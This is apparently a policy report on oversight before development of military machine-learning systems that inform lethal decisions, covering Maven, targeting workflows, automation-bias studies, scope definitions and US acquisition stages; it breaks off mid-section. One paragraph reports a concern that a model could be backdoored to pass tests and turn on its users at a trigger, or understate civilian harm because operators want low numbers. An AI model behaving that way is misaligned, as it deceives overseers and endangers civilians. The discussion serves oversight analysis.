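# Oversight before development of military machine learning systems that inform lethal decisions

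## How machine learning reaches decisions to kill

Armed forces use machine learning, which is software trained on examples instead of programmed with hand-written rules, to help choose what to attack. The software identifies vehicles and buildings in imagery, combines reports from many sensors, ranks possible targets and suggests which weapon to send. A person then decides whether to strike. This kind of software is called a decision support system because it gives people assessments, target recommendations or options but does not itself release a weapon.

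A military can test machine learning software that informs lethal decisions once it exists, supervise its use and investigate its mistakes. It can also set conditions that a project must meet before work begins, while it is still easy to change the design or drop the project. The right conditions depend on where the software is used in the decision process and how it goes wrong.

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision support platform. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence (AI) to its forces, initially for sorting drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner and now supplies the platform.

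### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which a military finds a possible target, identifies it, approves it, strikes it and assesses the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised these steps with Maven in an exercise series named Scarlet Dragon. The soldiers looked for potential targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest by priority, assigned them to firing units and fired.

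*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour American planning cycle for air strikes. Staff spend about a day developing and nominating targets, then match each target to a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and refuelling, and finally write the order for a day's flights. They have done much of the target listing in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters become inconsistent, which risks strikes on civilians or friendly troops. The manual process is therefore not an error-free baseline for comparison with machine learning.

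Machine learning can be used at nearly every step of a decision to kill, starting with detecting objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around them on the user's screen. These models are attractive because there is far more imagery than people can review. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Analysts remain responsible for checking the models' labels.

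Identification usually takes more than a picture, so machine learning is also used for fusion, which puts radar, intercepted signals, imagery and written reports on one map. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, fed data from 179 sources into its version of Maven in 2024, according to reporting that CSIS cites.

In late 2024 Palantir connected Maven to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred in a dispute over terms of use. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance.

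An algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers available for a given strike. According to CSIS, users can compare these options on factors that include time to strike, distance and fuel. They can order the strike from the same screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that, for artillery, the system automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the unit once a human has approved.

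Estimates of civilian harm have had less public attention. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, lists "collateral damage estimates" among the targeting tasks that AI-enabled tools perform or assist. Such an estimate forecasts how many civilians a weapon would kill or injure at a particular place and time, and a commander weighs it against the military gain. Even if the analyst has identified the target correctly, the strike may be unlawful because the forecast was too low.

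After a strike, software helps assess the damage. Klare describes a system that can review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Because these lists depend on the damage reports, a mistaken assessment can send aircraft back to a place unnecessarily.

### How a trained model fails

To build an object detector, engineers start with images in which people have marked the objects it should find. By December 2017, workers had labelled 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. The model is a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image and produces a score for each label. A training program compares the scores with the human labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times over the whole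 collection. Engineers then test the model on images they kept out of training.

The model learns whatever pattern separated missile launchers from other things in its training images, without being given a definition of a launcher. If most of the launchers in those images stood on sand, sand may raise an object's score. Engineers design and test the model for certain places, targets, sensors and enemy behaviour, which are called its operating conditions. Its measured accuracy therefore holds under those conditions but is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

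In a mild case of this problem, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. Probasco recounts how they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. That improvement depended on experienced users who noticed the decline and had engineers at hand. An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose, with camouflage and decoys, and has no reason to do so gradually.

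Old data can cause similar harm even when the model works correctly. A fused map combines several layers of data, and any of them may be out of date. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, pointed to maps that still did not show the building's civilian use.

When targets are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a detector scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It catches 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It will then flag 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so fewer than one in eleven flagged vehicles is a launcher. Raising the score needed to flag a vehicle removes some false alarms but also causes the detector to miss some real launchers. Setting this threshold requires a judgement about which mistake is worse,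 and someone makes that judgement long before an operator sees a flagged vehicle.

These failures are hard to check against a written specification. In conventional software, an engineer can usually point to the code that implements a requirement. If the program must reject any target inside a protected zone, some lines of code compare the target's coordinates with the zone, and a reviewer can read them. When a trained model must tell a launcher from a fuel tanker, no such lines exist. The model's code is generic arithmetic that could be used for unrelated tasks, and the behaviour that matters is spread across the weights, so a reviewer has to infer it from tests. Retraining to fix one fault can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

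The 18th Airborne Corps developed and tested Maven in 90-day rounds tied to its exercises, and the officer in charge set goals instead of fixed requirements. Probasco credits this flexibility with part of the system's success, and she is probably right for a product that has to keep improving. But it gives an outside reviewer less to judge the product against, unless someone has also written down which errors would be unacceptable.

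### Decision support and weapons

Military policy classifies systems mainly by what the human operator does, and only loosely by technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American definitions from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

| Class | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
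| Decision support system | Considers the output and makes every decision to attack | Maven Smart System |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Selects the target or target group; the weapon engages only that | A "fire and forget" guided missile |
| Autonomous weapon system | Activates the weapon, which can then select and engage targets without further intervention | A Patriot air defence battery in automatic mode |

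Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the 1980s the US military already had air defence systems, such as Patriot, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. They ran on expert systems, an earlier form of AI that relies on explicit rules, so a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. US policy classes such a weapon as a human-supervised autonomous system if operators can monitor and stop it.

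The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Combined systems are also hard to classify. Suppose software proposes a target, an officer accepts it, and a guided missile flies to it. Formally, a human selected the target and the missile is semi-autonomous. The software did most of the selecting, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover it because it is not a weapon. Whether a human really chose the target therefore depends largely on how much judgment the officer used in accepting it.

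### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

A recommendation can shape a decision even when the person is free to refuse it. When an officer reviews a list of forty candidate strikes, the system's ranking has already determined which forty appear and in what order. Speed adds to this influence. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who supervises a drone and receives a rapid list of targets, one of which is a civilian aircraft with the wrong tag. In the rush, the pilot may overlook the error. Refusing a recommendation also takes longer than accepting it, because the person has to find a reason to refuse.

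Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how prone future officers are to the bias. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, taken from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers had run in 2022. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether participants heard that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

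In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' model, which adjusted for background, gave rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent).

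This is fairly encouraging about training, but cadets are not serving officers, the two surveys were three years apart, and the design could not capture failures to act when no alert comes. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This may not show that distrust is the bigger problem, because the totals match the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm as adviser. They therefore probably include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

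Results look much worse where people cannot check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a quick series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol and asked whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers did not intend the task as a model of real drone procedures. Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was worthless, and it is not foolish for an unsure person to defer to a partner that seems competent.

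The experiments suggest that human approval works as a safeguard when the person has the time and independent information to disagree. Better software does not stop people from relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People can also wrongly distrust a system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

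### The Maven Smart System in service

According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercise to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. This result made Maven's reputation, but it compares an exercise with a war, and it does not measure how often either cell chose a wrong target.

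Army leaders wanted to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided these decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function) uses it, as do NATO allies. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended accounts from October 2026 to authorised personnel at every echelon of the units covered. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard is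 pursuing it too. Maven's uses have widened to include logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, so a growing share of its users may have nothing to do with strikes.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering officials to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The department's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes Feinberg's promise of "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. He signed the memo nine years after Project Maven began and on the tenth day of a war in which American forces were already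 using the system to choose targets.

That war, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 with American strikes on Iran. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it thinks was possible before. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. These averages do not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since staff work in parallel and may have prepared many fixed targets long before. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. RUSI judges that it is still unclear how much humans oversee the AI-enabled steps. There is good public information about the speed of targeting but almost none about errors, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

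### Three conditions before development

A military could impose three conditions to deal with these problems before it builds the next such system. Senior sign-off requires named officials above the programme to approve the work in writing before it can start or continue. In an adversarial review, people independent of the programme try to find how the system, or the case for building it, fails. Under a stop-and-escalate rule, work halts when a stated condition occurs, such as a detector missing its required accuracy in bad weather, and a higher authority decides whether to restart it.

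## Which systems the rules should cover

These three conditions should apply to machine learning that directly informs a lethal decision. Rules that cover only weapons would miss Maven, while rules that cover every program a headquarters uses in wartime would require senior officials to review even fuel scheduling. The scope should be clear enough that two officials would reach the same answer about the same system. A rough test to start with is whether an unnoticed error by the system would change who is attacked.

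### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

American policy starts from the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of Directive 3000.09, applies to the design, development, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew on board
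- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

The last exclusion removes decision support software, because such software does not release anything. The exclusion of unarmed platforms also removes the surveillance drone whose video the software searches for targets.

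The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets. Software that ranks targets on a missile battery's own computer must therefore meet the directive's standards for testing and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. The same software at a headquarters does not have to meet them, although a headquarters may assign targets to dozens of batteries. Adding decision support to the semi-autonomous class would close only part of this gap, because the directive exempts that class from senior review before development.

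The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons but has no rules for AI outside them. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, overstates this gap by describing it as a lack of rules on the use and testing of AI.

The directive's scope may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 exclusions remain the ones to use. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and named targeting recommendations as a possible cause alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

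CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would keep the rules tied to weapons but define the term more broadly. It argues that an autonomous weapon system should mean any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands munitions. This would cover battle management software that could order strikes by itself, but not Maven as American commanders describe it, because a person approves each strike. The directive's strictest rules exclude decision support both because it is not a weapon and because a human decides, and the proposal addresses only the first reason.

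### Drawing the line by influence or by risk

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" military decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and how to use it against a target) and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

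Maven's targeting functions clearly fall within this wording, but so do many other systems. "Recommend" is fairly narrow, but "support" could describe almost any program in a headquarters, and "materially" does not limit it because it applies only to "influence". The phrase "intended to" narrows the scope according to someone's purpose, which is a poor guide to a general language model that its maker sells for every kind of office work. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight of these uses, but he warned that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and would be hard to loosen in time as the technology improved.

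The House committee approved its bill, H.R. 8800, on 5 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, compares it with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished five days later. The Senate text is more detailed and would require, among other things, records of the data and logic behind target selection, while the House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang judged that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. The House bill had reached the full House by 21 July, when the Office of Management and Budget issued its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) on it. The House wording would bind the Pentagon only if it survived into the final act, and even then the Pentagon would write the guidelines.

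Britain starts with all AI and sorts it by risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers, for example, object detection in surveillance systems, decision support tools for planning operations and logistics, and language models in human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on commercial phone apps, and common office tools whose output poses little risk. The ministry concedes that a precise boundary is impossible and asks its staff to be pragmatic. Each use receives a risk rating based on impact and likelihood, which determines who must approve it. AI used in applying physical force, which the document calls "AI in kinetic effects", receives special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

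With this approach, a project team gains nothing by arguing that its software is not a weapon, but it can still argue about the rating. JSP 936 bases approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team can therefore give a target-ranking tool a lower rating by listing human review among its safeguards, though the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues suggests that human review may not work as intended. The special attention category may not solve this problem, because it clearly covers a guided weapon but less clearly covers a program that only produces a list.

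### The argument for separate rules

The fullest argument for covering decision support is in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Some of the argument's five premises are better supported than others.

Supporters of covering these systems point first to the gap in Directive 3000.09, which the directive's text confirms. They add that militaries already use such systems in decisions to kill, and cite Iran, Gaza and Ukraine. The public record on Maven supports this, at least for the American case.

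Their central premise is that the software shapes the decision before any person is involved, which they illustrate with an imagined strike. Analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its harm estimate. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. People make every choice in this example, but they choose among options the software produced and rely on its figures.

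A human staff also frames a commander's choices, so this premise alone does not show that software needs special treatment. But Clark notes that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work, while it is almost impossible to reconstruct how an AI system reached its answer. When one system does the work of several specialists, some of those checks disappear unless someone deliberately restores them.

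The fourth premise is that people under time pressure cannot verify the output. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who receives a recommendation from an allied country's model at 2.47 am. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal adviser, and has never met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The premise is strong for targets that appear suddenly or are about to move, but weaker for fixed sites, which staff can study for days before a strike.

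Finally, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that advanced AI fails in ways that ordinary software does not. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves well in tests but turns against its users when a certain signal appears. A model might also understate civilian harm because its operators want a low number. They say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments and that similar failures could plausibly occur in military systems. This support is weaker than what they offer for their other premises, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because false alarms, unfamiliar conditions and outdated maps are enough to put the wrong target on a list.

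The usual reply is that a human still decides. Israel's military made a similar argument in 2024, after journalists reported that officers in Gaza had relied heavily on target lists from a system named Lavender and had spent very little time on each name. According to The Cove, the military called the published figures baseless and stated that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The Cove takes no side on the figures, but argues that any force using AI recommendations on this scale needs a set procedure for human approval, whether officers spent 20 seconds on each target or 200. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

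A planned human check establishes who is responsible for a strike, but not whether that person can catch the software's mistakes. Finding that out is one of the main purposes of a review before development, so a project cannot reasonably skip the review by assuming the answer is yes. If the check is good, the team can show this and the review should be short.

The other objection, that broad rules would cover ordinary software, is stronger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways define decision support as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers, which would include a program that recommends when to service a lorry. When they discuss accountability, they use a narrower phrase, systems for "target generation or lethal force recommendations". That would exclude the lorry program, but it could also exclude a program that only estimates civilian harm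 or only summarises reports. The definition has to fall somewhere between the two.

### Five systems put to the test

The table compares how the three official approaches and the rough test would treat five kinds of software. Several entries are judgements, because none of the official texts addresses these exact cases.

| System | By weapon (Directive 3000.09) | By influence (House draft) | By risk (JSP 936) | Would an undetected error change who is attacked? |
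|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | Outside | Probably inside, as operational planning | Inside, probably with a low rating | Sometimes, indirectly |
| Image classifier that marks vehicles | Outside, unless part of a weapon system | Inside when used to develop targets | Inside | Yes, when used to find targets |
| Ranked target list | Outside, unless part of a weapon system | Inside | Inside | Yes |
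| Civilian-harm estimator | Outside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| General language model that summarises intelligence | Outside | Depends on its intended use | Inside, unless it counts as a low-risk office tool | Yes, when its summaries reach a target file |

A supply-planning system forecasts how much fuel and ammunition each base will need. If it sends too few small guided bombs to an air base, a commander there might cancel a strike or use a larger bomb that also kills people in the next house. Read literally, the test covers this system, because its error could change who dies. But the commander would know which bomb the aircraft carried and have a forecast of its effects. The error would limit the choice of weapons without giving anyone false information about the target.

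Errors by an image classifier can lead to deaths. If it labels a fuel tanker as a missile launcher and nobody challenges the label, an aircraft may destroy the tanker. It can also miss a real launcher, which then survives to fire. But the same classifier might count lorries at a port for an annual trade report, where an error is unlikely to kill anyone. Officials should therefore decide whether the rules apply to each use of a model, because a single decision about the model would be wrong for some of its uses.

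The ranked target list is the clearest case, and it can be badly ordered even if every target on it is lawful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. An officer who checks the first forty entries would find nothing improper, even though the launcher that most threatens friendly troops is ranked sixtieth.

The test should count harm to bystanders as well as the choice of target. Otherwise, a project team might claim that it doesn't cover a civilian-harm estimator, which does not choose targets. Suppose a commander will accept no more than five expected civilian deaths in a strike on a particular building. If the estimator predicts three when a sound forecast would have been twelve, the commander approves an attack that they would otherwise have refused. The US Department of Defense already takes harm to bystanders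 into account for weapons, because the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage. A civilian-harm estimate may also be the hardest of the five outputs for a human to check, because an analyst can compare a label with the picture but has nothing to compare a casualty forecast with until after the strike.

Language models are the hardest systems to classify. Suppose one summarises forty reports about a building and leaves out the one that records a family moving in. If an analyst puts the summary in the target file, the family can be killed as a result. The same model poses no such danger when the analyst uses it to draft a leave rota. JSP 936 warns that credible but incorrect output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. However, it exempts office tools only if their risk is low, and that risk can change as soon as someone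 copies a paragraph into another document.

### Narrowing the test

The test is too broad because an undetected error in a weather forecast or a tanker aircraft's maintenance schedule can send aircraft to a different target. Two limits would make the test usable.

One limit is to count an error only if it could mislead someone about what the target is, where it is, how much it matters or who is near it. This excludes the supply planner and the weather forecast but keeps the other four systems. It also excludes a supply error that leads to the use of a larger bomb, even if that bomb kills people in the house next to the target. Ordinary safety and quality controls would have to deal with such errors.

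The rules can also reasonably exclude systems whose output is far removed from a lethal decision. A model's summary of ten years of political reporting may influence a war plan and, through it, thousands of strikes, but by then analysts and planners will have compared the summary with other sources and written their own assessments. Passing a system's output through other software before a decision should not be enough to exempt the system.

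With both limits, the definition would run as follows. A machine learning system directly informs a lethal decision if:

- its output reaches the people who nominate or approve targets, either as it stands or through other software; and
- an undetected error in that output could change who is attacked or harmed, by misleading those people about what a target is, where it is, how much it matters or who is near it.

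Applied to Maven, the rules cover object detection, fusion, target ranking and harm estimates, but not budgeting and force-readiness functions. They also cover a machine translation of an intercepted telephone call if the translation goes into a target file, because a wrong name or address in the transcript could send a missile to the wrong house. An old map that involves no machine learning is covered only when a covered program relies on it, since it then becomes part of the system.

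The definition still leaves room for dispute. An analyst who changes a few words in a summary has not written a separate assessment, and someone will have to judge how much work is enough. JSP 936 helpfully recommends that where AI gives "advice" to an operator, the project team should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they came from, to understand how much influence the AI has. If the analyst has no other sources, the assessment only restates the model's summary.

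### Systems split into modules

A programme could avoid even this definition by dividing its system into parts. Suppose five different contractors supply the detector, the map that fuses its labels with other reports, the program that sorts the results, the program that matches weapons to targets, and the harm estimator. The detector's supplier can say that its product only labels pictures, and the sorting program's supplier can say that its product only sorts records. Each can add that somebody further along will catch any mistake, and no contractor admits to having built a targeting system. The way a military describes its system can have the same effect. According to The Cove, Israel's military described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

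Splitting the system also hides how errors add up. Suppose the rules allow each module to produce misleading outputs for up to 3 per cent of targets, and each of the five modules passes with a rate of 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of targets will have at least one misleading output (1 − 0.98^5). Real modules often share sources, so their errors may not be independent. Fewer targets may then be affected, but the errors will be harder to notice, because two modules that rely on the same outdated map will agree and an officer may take their agreement as confirmation.

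The remedy is to apply the definition to the whole chain, from the sensor to the person who approves the strike, and to cover every machine learning module in it. CSIS comes close to this in arguing that the chain of software that finds, selects and strikes targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. JSP 936 also requires project teams to consider failures that cascade from one system to another. A complete review would be a large task for a system with as many data sources as Maven, so reviewers could start with the outputs whose errors no independent source would reveal.

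Systems can also become lethal gradually. CSIS describes how Delta, Ukraine's battle management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It gained other functions one at a time, including live video with AI analysis and the identification of friendly and enemy forces, so a review at the start would have covered only a map. Similarly, when Palantir connected Claude to Maven, a general language model became part of a targeting system without anyone starting a new weapons programme. Officials therefore need to apply the definition again whenever a programme connects a new module, adds a data source or puts an existing model to a new use.

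The project's own staff are often best placed to apply this test, but they have an obvious reason to conclude that their system falls outside the rules. Directive 3000.09 offers a precedent. It calls for Pentagon acquisition guidance that requires officials to document a finding that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. A similar record for decision-support systems could describe the whole chain, explain why an undetected error would or would not change who is attacked, and name the official who reached that conclusion.

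## When development begins in defence procurement

Directive 3000.09 ties its earliest review of a weapon to formal development, when a programme leaves research and prototyping and officials commit to building a system for use. For a missile, that stage starts when an official signs and dates a decision, but software that ranks targets can reach a headquarters without anyone making such a decision. A rule that applies "before development" therefore has to name the event that triggers it, and the right event depends on how the military buys the system.

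### The standard American stages

The Pentagon buys most large weapons in a fixed sequence of stages, set out in the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). Gates separate the stages, and work may not pass a gate until a named authority approves.

| Stage | Main activity | Decision that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Laboratories and companies explore techniques | None tied to a particular programme |
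| Solution analysis | Staff compare ways of meeting a military need | Materiel Development Decision |
| Technology maturation | Companies build prototypes and reduce technical risk | Milestone A |
| Formal development | Developers build and test the full system | Milestone B |
| Production and fielding | Factories make the system and units receive it | Milestone C |

At Milestone B, officials commit the money for development contracts. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for the Pentagon's procurement staff, the programme must first show that it has adequately reduced every source of risk, including technology, enemy threats, manufacturing and cost. The list does not mention the risk of striking the wrong people, but it is open-ended, so a reviewer could add it.

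A gate for targeting software could go at any of these decisions. At the Materiel Development Decision, officials can still ask whether the need calls for machine learning at all. At Milestone A, they can set conditions on the training data before anyone has paid for much of it. By Milestone B, they have prototypes and test results to examine, but usually also a favoured design. According to the guide, a programme may satisfy the Milestone B requirements earlier, when the Pentagon asks companies for development proposals, and the later review then deals with any significant changes since. An independent reviewer who first sees the programme at Milestone B may therefore arrive after the main decision has been made.

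### Software and rapid routes

The standard sequence is one of six routes that the Pentagon has offered since 2020. Programme managers choose a route to suit what they are buying, and can combine routes if they get approval.

Most new targeting software would take the software route. In March 2025 the defence secretary made this the preferred route for software in weapon systems. In the first of its two phases, planning, the team writes its strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the second, execution, it builds and releases the software in short cycles, starting with the smallest version useful to users. The move from planning to execution is the closest equivalent to Milestone B and the natural place for a gate. After that, the route is designed for a steady flow of releases, with no further traditional milestones.

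The middle tier route is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, each meant to take no more than five years. It skips the formal milestones, so the main opportunity for a gate is the decision to admit a programme to the route. The urgent route, for needs that arise in current operations, leaves even less time before fielding.

The Pentagon has not been strict about entry to the middle tier. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 18 of 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. For most systems, this meant that nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions, and some programmes were still at the laboratory stage. Eight of the 18 were still in the middle tier, and seven of those still had immature technology. More worrying for oversight, 11 programmes had started since 2018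 without identifying their critical technologies, the new elements on which success depends. The Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle took seven years to identify its critical technologies.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start, or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed. That requirement would amount to a gate, but the auditors were concerned about late delivery, and most of the systems they examined were hardware such as satellites, missiles and vehicles. A maturity rule for machine learning would also have to specify the operating conditions in which the team had demonstrated the software.

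### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

An executive order of April 2025 directed the Pentagon to make its buying faster and more flexible. The Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy in response that November, and Congress added its own reforms in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Three of these changes affect early gates.

The level at which officials make decisions is changing. The services are replacing programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, each running a group of related programmes. The U.S. Air Force describes the change as decentralising authority and resources by mission area. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, a trade analysis, reports that officials will also recommend ways to delegate decisions on programmes. An approval may then come from someone who knows the system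 better but also has a larger stake in delivering it.

The strategy also calls for replacing the analysis of alternatives, the formal study in which staff compare ways to meet a need. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process for setting joint requirements replaced the old one in January 2026. The old processes were slow, and replacing them need not weaken oversight, but they were where someone had to write down why the military needed a system before it chose one.

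The third change concerns targeting directly. According to GAO, the strategy proposes exploring a route for building, testing and delivering whole "kill chains", the linked systems that find and strike a target, within 24 months of an operational request. These chains would use products already on the market. A single route for the whole chain would make it easier to review the modules together, provided that the 24-month schedule includes a review.

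For AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) summarises its main orders. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The board could therefore waive an oversight requirement that applies before development if it exists only in Pentagon policy, but not if Congress has written it into law.

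Congress has so far legislated mainly on the assessment of AI models. The 2026 defence act ordered a cross-functional team to write a department-wide assessment framework, including performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires each part of the department to set risk requirements for each use of AI and verify before deployment that the system meets its benchmarks. This verification comes after the team has chosen the data and the model.

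### What the guidance asks of a targeting programme

The software route's planning phase could serve as a gate, depending on what a team has to produce in it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this with an imaginary programme that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They traced it through the planning documents the rules require, then did the same for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison was meant to separate gaps that matter for AI from gaps that affect all software.

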